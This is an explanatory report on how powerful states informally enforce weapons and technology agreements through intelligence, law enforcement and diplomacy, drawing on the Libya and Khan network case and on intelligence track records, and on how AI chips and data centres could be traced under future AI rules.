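# How powerful states informally enforce international technology agreements through intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy, and what this means for AI standards

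## Why international technology agreements depend on powerful states

International technology agreements are rules that governments adopt together to limit dangerous uses of a technology. The best known are the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Others cover the export of sensitive goods and, since about 2019, artificial intelligence. Many include some way to check whether members follow the rules, but almost none lets anyone impose serious penalties on a member that breaks them. In practice, a few powerful states, above all the United States, enforce the agreements by using their own intelligence services to find breaches and their own courts, sanctions and diplomats to respond.

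Informal enforcement is when states detect and remedy breaches of an international agreement on their own authority, outside any procedure the agreement lays down. A remedy is anything that stops, reverses or penalises the breach. Only great powers can routinely provide remedies. A great power here is a state whose intelligence reach, markets or security ties let it put pressure on others worldwide. The United States and China qualify, and so does the European Union because of its market.

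### The formal route and the veto

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors report to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the agency can go no further. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA supplies information, while the Council decides on trade restrictions, travel bans, asset freezes or military action. Even then, Council sanctions depend on each UN member to apply them at home.

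The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, follows the same model. It inspects, investigates alleged attacks and supervises the destruction of stockpiles. It can suspend some of a member's rights under the chemical weapons treaty, but it also needs the UN Security Council to impose harsher penalties. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

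Formal enforcement sometimes works. After an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, IAEA inspectors confirmed breaches, the agency's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions that helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal. But any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution, so the Council cannot penalize one of them or a state that one of them chooses to protect.

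Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the UN Security Council unanimously warned that it would impose penalties if Syria broke its commitments. Chemical attacks continued. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have sanctioned Syrian officials and companies over the attacks. That October, a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In November, Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. OPCW members eventually suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The investigators had identified the attacker, but the system had no way to enforce the finding. The forceful response came from outside the system, when the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical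 weapons sites in April 2018 without the Council's authorisation.

### What informal enforcement involves

Enforcing an agreement informally takes four steps. A state must detect the breach, convince others that it is real, choose a response, and get a remedy from that response. It has to convince others because it usually needs a port, bank, court or vote that it doesn't control. The last step can fail even when the first three succeed, since a government can prove a violation beyond doubt and impose sanctions for twenty years without changing anything.

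Intelligence services do most of the detection and provide much of the information used for persuasion. Law enforcement covers arrests, prosecutions, fines and seizures of goods, and it requires a person, company or cargo that some court can reach. Diplomacy covers offers and threats to governments, including threats of sanctions and promises to lift them.

The choice among these tools depends heavily on who broke the rule. Police cannot arrest a government that runs a secret weapons programme, so the only remedy short of force is to make that government prefer compliance. Private smugglers and manufacturers are not parties to treaties. A treaty instead obliges the state where they operate to control them, so enforcement means getting that state to act or catching them elsewhere. Many cases involve both governments and private violators, and the host government may be unable or unwilling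 to stop its own citizens, or secretly involved.

### The Khan network and Libya

The discovery and dismantling of Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003 is the most complete example, as it involved intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. Libya had ratified the NPT in 1975. Its supplier was a smuggling network led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant and turned the purchasing network behind it into an export business. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the treaty's own mechanisms could do little about the supplier.

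Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion, usually in gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. Libya bought 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more from Khan in the late 1990s, then ordered an entire plant with 10,000 machines of a better design. That plant needed roughly a million parts, many of which came from a factory in Malaysia through Dubai, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

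The IAEA later acknowledged that it had been unaware of Libya's enrichment programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*. A senior US intelligence official, however, said that the United States had seen indications of it since the late 1990s. The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, had spent years placing agents inside Khan's network. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) gives the fullest unclassified chronology of how they used what they learned. William Tobey served on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff and drew on interviews with nine former officials, so his account is well informed and also rather favourable to the people in it.

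In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Saif Qaddafi, the son of Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi, and Musa Kusa, the leader's intelligence chief, told MI6 that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. Meetings in April, May and August made no progress because the Libyans wanted a reward first and resisted verification. In September, Muammar Qaddafi conceded that "visits" by experts might be acceptable, but nobody set a date.

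That autumn the agents in the network learned that centrifuge parts were going to Libya on a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*. Stopping the ship would alert Khan, so Bush and the CIA's director, George Tenet, first approached Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. On 25 September, in a New York hotel suite, Tenet showed Musharraf blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. He argued mainly that Khan had stolen Pakistan's secrets and sold them, because Khan was a national hero and this gave Musharraf more reason to act against him than the spread of nuclear technology did.

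On 3 October (4 October according to RUSI), the *BBC China* docked at Taranto in southern Italy, with the consent of the German and Italian governments. The ship was less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. Officials removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, which the manifest listed as used machine parts. Bush administration officials later presented the seizure as a triumph for the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new US-led arrangement for stopping such cargoes, but Tenet denied that the initiative had much to do with the seizure.

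A British officer confronted the Libyans about the seizure on 7 October. They replied that people unaware of the talks had placed the order, and they agreed to a visit by American and British experts, which began on 19 October. RUSI notes that the seized cargo gave Britain and the United States physical proof they could show without exposing some of the sources who had led them to it.

Libya still hid much of its nuclear programme during the October visit. In late November the CIA and MI6 negotiators produced further evidence, including a recording of Khan. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libya admitted to having a nuclear weapons programme, 25 tons of mustard agent and a set of bomb designs. Negotiators settled the wording of a public renunciation through six hours of argument in London on 16 December and a telephone call from the British prime minister, Tony Blair, to Qaddafi.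 Libya announced the renunciation on 19 December. By the end of March 2004 the Americans and British had removed the uranium gas, the centrifuge components and the longer-range missiles by air and sea.

The seizure led to a raid in Johannesburg, where investigators found a system built to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Tobey counts arrests on three continents. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004, and Musharraf then pardoned him, which illustrates the limits of law enforcement when a suspect's own government holds him.

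The formal institutions became involved only at the end. Libya informed the IAEA of its secret work on 20 December 2003, the day after announcing it publicly. Hart and Kile report in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that in March 2004 the IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance, sent the finding to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and commended Libya for its corrective steps. The Security Council declined to consider punishment.

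The treaties still affected the outcome. Libya's draft statements presented its decision as a return to compliance with them, and Tobey argues that export controls had already raised the programme's costs and pushed it towards inferior suppliers. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks, said this legal background helped persuade the Libyans. States are in a much stronger position to enforce an agreement informally when the target has already signed it.

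The intelligence services also missed some things. The states that stopped the *BBC China* did not notice another shipment of centrifuge components, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to an IAEA report carried by Business Recorder. Libya disclosed that shipment itself, but did not disclose several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which became known only after Qaddafi's fall in 2011.

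### How much did the seizure matter?

Libya had already made its main admissions when US forces captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq on 13 December, the day after the second team of experts finished its visit. This timing weakens Vice President Dick Cheney's argument. Like other Bush administration officials, he credited American force, and he liked to note that Libya made its announcement within days of the capture. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the bargaining with Libya, the sight of the captured Saddam made Qaddafi hesitate.

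The claim that the *BBC China* seizure sped up Libya's cooperation is harder to dismiss. American officials told reporters that it had, and the timing fits. Six months of talks had produced no date for inspections, but inspectors were in the country sixteen days after the ship reached port. However, a senior intelligence official quoted by the Arms Control Association denied that the seizure was the trigger, since the talks were already well under way.

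Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, trace secret meetings between American, British and Libyan officials back to May 1999, when, according to the chief US negotiator, Libya offered to give up its weapons programmes. The Clinton administration set the offer aside because it thought the weapons threat was modest and wanted Libya to settle the dispute over the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie first. Sanctions had meanwhile damaged Libya's economy. The country was pumping half as much oil in 2003 as at its peak in the 1970s, and its prime minister said that the weapons consumed scarce resources for little military or political use. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that military force was one factor in Libya's decision to disarm, and probably not the most important. They also credit sanctions, the intelligence reach that the seizure demonstrated, and repeated assurances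 that the United States wanted a change of policy, not of regime.

*They Will Laugh at Us* centres its argument on those assurances. Libya had taken American threats seriously since the air strikes of 1986 but kept building. The threats became even more credible after the attacks of September 2001, but Libya spent $100 million or more on Khan's enrichment plant. The paper argues that Qaddafi needed to believe he would not be punished anyway if he confessed. Until then, his negotiators admitted only what the other side already knew.

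Libya was already negotiating before the seizure, and sanctions and years of isolation better explain why. The seizure and the November evidence probably mattered most because they made a partial confession useless. Had the CIA and MI6 known less, Libya might well have surrendered its ageing chemical stocks, kept quiet about the centrifuges and collected most of the same benefits. This is a judgement about a single case in which several pressures coincided.

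The case was also favourable because Libya badly wanted relief from American sanctions, which only the United States could grant, and no permanent member of the Security Council was shielding it as Russia shielded Syria. The aftermath has made a repeat less likely. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, writes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that many already felt cheated. North Korean officials now cite Qaddafi's overthrow, which Western powers supported, as a reason to keep their own weapons.

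### The AI standards that exist in late 2026

Informal enforcement needs a rule to enforce, and for AI there are few that a state could clearly break.

The one treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. It obliges parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union had ratified it on 15 May 2026. Albania's signature in June brought the number of signatories to 21, by the Council of Europe's count, but signing alone does not oblige a party to carry out the treaty. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. In mid-2026, the Dutch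 Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

The convention's obligations are also loose for the most powerful AI systems. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Private companies build nearly all advanced AI, and each party may either apply the convention's duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option in a declaration recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention provides for no international inspectors or penalties. Parties report on their progress to a conference of their own representatives and settle disagreements by negotiation.

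In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and researchers meet to compare approaches. The panel could in time give states a shared account of the problem, as climate scientists' assessments did for emissions. But neither body makes rules that a state could violate.

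Technical standards are more specific. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, describes how a company should manage AI, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks and keep records. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had found that early standard-setting of this kind had little oversight or certification behind it. Independent auditors now certify companies against 42001. Adoption is voluntary, and the heaviest penalty under the scheme itself is losing the certificate, although a government or a large customer can make certification a condition of doing business. The standard governs procedures and does not limit what an AI system may be able to do, so a company could comply fully and still build something dangerous.

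The G20, a group of the largest economies, has had AI principles since 2019. Turobov (2025) notes in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* that they are explicitly non-binding. Britain, which holds the group's presidency in 2027, wants to go further with a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four aims for it on 30 November 2026, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The second and third aims come closest to rules that a developer could be caught breaking. The announcement mentions no penalties and leaves open whether the compact would bind anyone, and Britain's AI Security Institute has not yet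 published the standards meant to give the compact substance.

Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027. The United States, the government most able to enforce it, has so far been unsympathetic. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports the plan alongside a September post in which President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

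## How intelligence services have found, missed and misjudged secret weapons programmes

A government that wants to enforce an agreement first has to find breaches of it. Most of the evidence on how well intelligence services do this comes from secret nuclear programmes, with less from biological weapons programmes. The services have a better record than their famous failures suggest, but they have done worst against states that worked hard to hide their programmes.

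### What each method can and cannot show

Satellite images show construction much more clearly than its purpose. Analysts compare pictures of the same ground over months, looking for excavation, cooling pipes, ventilation shafts and new fences, and infrared sensors can detect the heat of a running reactor. Early American spy satellites photographed India's nuclear sites, but analysts learned little from the pictures, according to Nicholas Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. They needed to know whether India would build a bomb, which its leaders had not yet decided. The last stage of a programme, turning bomb material into a working weapon, may not be visible at all because it can fit in a small laboratory, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out.

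Intercepted calls and messages can show what people intend and who gives the orders. A suspect's own words are also hard to deny, as Libya's negotiators found when the CIA and MI6 presented their recording of Khan. But intelligence services have to know whose communications to intercept, and careful people running a secret programme can avoid interception by using couriers or meeting in person.

A human source can report things that sensors cannot detect. Taiwan began looking into building a nuclear bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. American officials suspected this by the early 1970s and obtained promises to stop, but they could not tell from satellite images whether Taiwan was keeping its word. Chang Hsien-yi knew, because he was deputy director of the institute that ran the nuclear work, and he reported to the CIA during the 1980s. In January 1988 the agency moved him to the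 United States, and the US government then pressed Taiwan into closing its main research reactor.

Sources like Chang take years to recruit, and they can lie or guess, as an Iraqi informant did before the 2003 invasion. Surveillance is also making them harder to run. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes how in 2010 the Emirati services needed only a month of camera footage, travel data and phone records to identify the Israeli team that had killed a Hamas official in Dubai. By 2018, according to a senior CIA technology officer, surveillance in many places was so thorough that local services could locate the agency's officers without following them.

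Procurement and financial records, which cover orders, shipments, front companies and bank transfers, are useful because few firms make the special steels, pumps and electronics that a centrifuge plant needs. But most of these goods also have ordinary uses, and a middleman can hide the real buyer. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War estimates by American, British and German agencies, wrote in Good Authority in 2018 that the agencies judged import-heavy programmes less accurately than others. British and American intelligence agencies were watching Khan when he started out as a buyer of parts, but both still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

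### From fragments to a judgement

No single method can settle most questions, so analysts combine several and then state how sure they are. American agencies assess how likely a claim is to be true separately from how good the evidence for it is. High confidence usually means that they have solid information from several sources, while low confidence means that the information is thin, doubtful or hard to fit together.

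North Korean and Syrian officials began discussing the al-Kibar reactor in Syria as early as 1997, according to American officials cited by VOA, and construction started around 2001 in the desert beside the Euphrates. American agencies suspected nuclear dealings between the two countries for several years but didn't know where to look. They eventually picked out a large, plain building in satellite images, with outer walls and a roof that hid the reactor's shape. By spring 2007 the United States also had photographs from inside, which showed that the reactor closely resembled the one at Yongbyon in North Korea that made plutonium for bombs.

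Analysts then inferred by elimination that the building was for producing plutonium. It had no power lines or switching equipment, so it was not there to supply electricity, and officials thought it poorly suited to research, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. When officials briefed reporters in April 2008, they had high confidence that North Korea had helped and that Syria meant to produce plutonium, 6abc reported. They had only low confidence that the plutonium was for weapons, partly because the site had no plant for separating it from spent fuel. The low rating seems to have reflected this missing evidence more than any convincing peaceful explanation.

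Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom, puzzled analysts for longer. American and allied agencies had known of the site "for the past several years" when they announced it in September 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. But a tunnel on a military base could have held many things, and only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about it. An intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that analysts became more confident that year, when Iran began installing equipment for centrifuges. *Qom Q As*, a set of prepared US government answers, explains that officials had held back because they wanted the "strongest possible case". Agencies can therefore know of a site for years before they are able to act on it.

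### Programmes that stayed hidden

Iraq kept a much larger effort secret. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, mainly by electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnets to sort atoms by weight. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as wasteful, so few analysts were looking for it. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha but saw only what Iraq had declared. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed the enrichment plant at Tarmiya without knowing what it was. The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat, when a defector described it and inspectors with unusual powers searched the country.

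The Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat escaped exposure for longer still. Moscow set it up around 1973, the year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, as a network of apparently civilian drug and vaccine institutes. It employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had strong suspicions, especially after anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat and some Western scientists believed it. Satellites were of little help because bacteria for vaccines and for weapons grow in much the same tanks. The scale of the work became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, followed him to the West in 1992.

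In 1978 Argentina began work on a secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project, according to Bollfrass's article *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*. American, British and West German estimates did not mention the plant before Argentina's president announced it in November 1983, though the CIA later wrote that it had known of it since 1981. A former Argentine official offers a possible explanation: an American embassy attaché asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and the Argentines camouflaged everything and gave him a sham tour.

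The start dates below are approximate, since most programmes begin with a decision that nobody announces.

| Programme | Began | Outsiders identified it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, nuclear weapons research | late 1960s | early 1970s | a few years |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years |
| Argentina, Pilcaniyeu | 1978 | 1981 or 1983 | 3 to 5 years |
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years |
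| Syria, al-Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 | 2009, with high confidence | 3 years |

Syria's al-Kibar reactor had not started running when Israel destroyed it, and Fordow had no working centrifuges when Iran's opponents exposed it. Six years was soon enough to stop al-Kibar because reactors take so long to build. But the Soviet Union had been making biological weapons for years before Pasechnik defected and exposed the programme.

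### How often the estimates were right

Researchers who have studied the declassified record disagree even about whether intelligence agencies more often overestimated or underestimated weapons programmes. Alexander Montgomery began counting American misjudgements in a 2006 conference paper, *Misunderestimation*, and published a fuller study with Adam Mount in 2014. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that, between the two, Montgomery checked what American agencies had written about 16 suspected bomb programmes, from wartime Germany's to Iraq's. The agencies had overstated what nine of the 16 countries could do.

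Montgomery's main explanation is that existing policy influences analysis. For example, American warnings about North Korean uranium enrichment grew more alarming in the early 2000s, just as the Bush administration took a harder line. Montgomery considered those warnings dubious in 2010, but that November North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall with some 2,000 centrifuges. With only 16 cases, one or two such reversals would noticeably change the result.

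Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion. By his count, American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates like the American claims about Iraq in 2002 and 2003. India's first nuclear test is an example of the more common error. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full underground one, though it said India could arrange a simple demonstration at short notice. India exploded a device in May 1974, and neither British nor American intelligence gave any warning.

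*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) covers a shorter period in more detail. Miller scored American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons, and found that nearly 80% of those he could test were correct. In 1957 and 1958, analysts were right in six of the 14 cases where they treated an outcome as certain. Between 1960 and 1966, they were right in 29 of 31 such cases. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms about allies such as West Germany and Japan. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from those mistakes. In an appendix, he questions whether spy satellites, which arrived in 1959 and 1960, could explain it instead, since they were mostly pointed at other countries.

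The studies partly disagree because they cover different sets of countries. Montgomery's sample consists of states already under suspicion, so it leaves out countries that American analysts rightly dismissed. Miller's includes Denmark, Norway and many others that had nothing to hide. High accuracy on such countries is reassuring for a government trying to avoid false accusations, but it is weak evidence that the government would catch a determined cheat. American accuracy rose overall after 1958 but fell for Israel, which was building a secret weapons programme.

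Intelligence services can also judge a state's intentions correctly and still miss an important facility. Bollfrass rates several British and American assessments of Argentina as accurate because analysts doubted that it wanted a bomb, and it probably did not. But those analysts did not know that its enrichment plant existed, which would count as a failure for anyone enforcing a treaty that requires states to declare such plants.

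The largest gap in the evidence, which no researcher can fill, is the programmes that nobody has ever found. Suppose that ten states ran secret programmes and intelligence services found six. Historians would know of only those six, so the services would appear to have a perfect record when their true rate was 60%. A judgement that a country has no programme also counts as correct until someone proves otherwise. Defectors and lost wars have corrected the record for the Soviet Union and Iraq, but a state that has had neither may still have a hidden programme. Vague wording hides further errors. Miller had to leave out 54 of 253 judgements because they relied on words like "could" or "might". Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that he usually gave a "vague and unconvincing" answer when trainees asked for the agency's score.

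Officials' stated confidence also deserves some suspicion. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 security officials from over forty NATO members and partner countries, and found widespread overconfidence. These were individual judgements, so the finding may not fully apply to formal estimates, which pass through several agencies.

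### What made a programme visible

Nuclear programmes are easier to find than biological ones, mainly because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, while Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, needed no comparably rare ingredient. Making either nuclear material usually takes a reactor or an enrichment plant, which is expensive, slow to build and hard to disguise completely. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on production of the material rather than on the bomb itself.

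A large site makes a secret programme easier to find, but usually only once someone has a reason to look at the site. American satellites could photograph eastern Syria long before analysts knew that one building there mattered. The largest AI data centres are also conspicuous. Size also makes a programme harder to measure after it is discovered. Bollfrass found that estimates got worse as programmes grew larger and more complex.

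Foreign suppliers give outsiders more places to look for a secret programme. The agents inside Khan's network are the best example of this leading to detection, but Bollfrass's finding on imports suggests that such success should not be expected as a rule. A supplier's records show what someone bought, but analysts still have to work out whether the buyer can get it working. Montgomery argued, citing Libya and Iraq, that secret foreign help is often poor and sometimes sets a programme back.

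A secret programme with a large staff is likely to be exposed eventually, though not necessarily soon, because each employee might talk. Argentina's dozen insiders were easier to control than Taiwan's research staff. But the Soviet Union kept Biopreparat's secret for 16 years, despite its tens of thousands of workers, because it could stop nearly all of them from leaving.

Bollfrass also found that stricter IAEA inspections were associated with better intelligence estimates, even where inspectors only checked nuclear material accounts at declared plants. Their presence made it harder to hide other work nearby. A treaty with no power to punish violations can therefore still help states that punish them on their own.

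### Does AI help the searcher or the hider?

AI already helps detect secret weapons programmes. Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to find suspicious purchases in trade, shipping and bank data, and the body that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. AI can also help a state hide a programme. Allison and Herzog argue that language models could replace some of the scarce experts a weapons programme needs, and that combining these models with 3D printing could let a state make parts it would once have had to import. Intelligence agencies would then have fewer potential defectors to learn from and fewer suppliers to watch.

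They put the contest into a simple model. One index, P, measures the tools available to the hider and another, D, those available to the searcher. The hider's advantage is P − D, which starts at 20 − 50 = −30, so the searcher is well ahead. The chance of detecting a secret programme falls as that gap closes, though never below 10%. The model then adds up the programmes that escape over ten years:

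R = ∫ λ(1 − p) dt

Here λ is the yearly rate of attempts, p is the chance of detection, and the probability of at least one undetected programme is 1 − e^(−R). The rate starts at 0.05 a year, or one attempt every twenty years, and can rise up to fourfold once hiders are far ahead.

The searcher improves in steps, because governments tend to invest after a crisis. The "larger, earlier" column assumes three big improvements, such as new infrared satellites, within six years instead of two modest ones.

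| How fast the hider's tools improve | Chance of an undetected programme in ten years, modest upgrades | Larger, earlier upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years | 16% | under 1% |
| Doubling about every 2 years | 30% | 12% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 76% | 59% |

The chance of detection depends mostly on when the hider overtakes the searcher. With the modest upgrades, a hider who is ten points behind is caught about 98% of the time, and one who is ten points ahead only about 12% of the time. The hider overtakes the searcher after six years at the slowest pace of AI progress and after about one year at the fastest, where the larger upgrades add only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that quickly, governments would do better to restrict the tools themselves, or to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb, than to rely on better detection.

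The direction of that conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are not forecasts, and Allison and Herzog do not present them as such. They chose the index values, which determine much of the outcome: the hider's index can reach 120, while the searcher's reaches only 82 even with the larger upgrades. They also check their rate of attempts against four secret programmes discovered since 1991, so the check leaves out any that were never discovered. On the other hand, their slowest scenario has AI models stalling at the level of a capable graduate student, which models have already passed.

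The hider's main obstacle is still physical. A model can help design a centrifuge, but the hider still has to build thousands of them, feed them uranium and power them for months. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery's more recent argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into weapons programmes, and reply that general-purpose AI is different because so many people already use it. Their reply may hold for design work, but it is less convincing for construction, where Libya had ready-made designs and a willing supplier and still failed. AI could help the hider considerably more with biological weapons, which need much less industrial equipment.

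The effect on human sources may matter sooner. CSIS reports that China's Ministry of State Security has developed an AI system that can track American spies, and facial recognition lets a service search years of footage for everyone a suspected officer has met. Insiders exposed Biopreparat and told Washington about Taiwan's programme, so a state that can identify such people early removes the method that worked best where satellites failed. CSIS expects open-source data to fill only part of the gap. Even with better collection, services can still misread what they collect. Israel obtained a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before the October 2023 attack, and an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise matched it, but her superiors did not believe that Hamas would carry it out.

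## What intelligence could reveal about a breach of AI rules

How much an intelligence service could learn about a breach of AI rules depends mainly on what the rules cover. Breaking a cap on chips or data centres requires physical equipment that someone has to make, ship and connect to a power supply. A forbidden training run may take place in a data centre that is itself legal, and forbidden research may need only a few people and one server. When a developer skips a safety test, weakens a safeguard or fails to report an accident, nothing changes that is visible from outside its offices.

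Governments have so far shown most interest in the obligations that are hardest to check. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would have developers disclose risks, report incidents and accept independent checks, whereas international limits on chips, training and research appear only in draft treaties.

### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to track than most sensitive goods because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with access to those companies' records could count new chips as they leave the factory.

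Outsiders can already trace most chips without such access. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many chips were sold from chip makers' reported revenue, then assigns them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use these data to report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. These figures are in H100-equivalents, so one powerful chip can count as two or more. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers, which Epoch AI groups together, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify many of these owners and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

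Tracing 78% of the chips is weak evidence that anyone could catch a cheat. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five large American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and these companies publish accounts. The 78% therefore mostly reflects owners with little reason to hide, the same problem as with American nuclear estimates in the 1960s. The estimate of how many chips are missing is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that correcting a double count of some of Oracle's chips removed about a million H100-equivalents from the "other" category, which is as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for in total.

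Epoch AI's *FAQ* also explains that the ownership data do not cover where chips are, and that chips rented to an AI developer count as the cloud company's, so the data don't show who uses them. The method tracks sales, so it misses secret resales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. Many of those chips probably still appear in the ownership data under their first buyer.

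Customs records can reveal some of this traffic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this method, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. Chinese companies' known legal holdings were just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, but smuggling may well explain much of the gap. Mismatched trade records are another clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such a mismatch suggests that chips are being diverted, and roughly how many, but investigators still have to find out who has them.

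### Finding data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts usually start looking for AI data centres with leads from company announcements, news reports and other databases, then check satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county and found freshly cleared land and buildings like some that Amazon had put up in Indiana. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. By counting and measuring the cooling units, they can also estimate how much power the computers draw. They expect this estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

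Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. That figure was already out of date. It appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which announced the database in November 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 26% of global AI computing power as of the end of March. Coverage had reached 44%, across 86 sites, by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% by 3 December, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Even so, a small public group roughly tripled its coverage in about a year, mainly, it seems, by looking harder. This suggests that the 15% figure reflected the group's effort more than the share of chips that can be found.

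Most of the computing power that Epoch AI has not found is probably in smaller facilities. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a lot. It thinks it has found nearly all of the very largest sites, although it has searched less thoroughly outside the United States. It estimates that the largest site it knows of, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with 1,037 MW.

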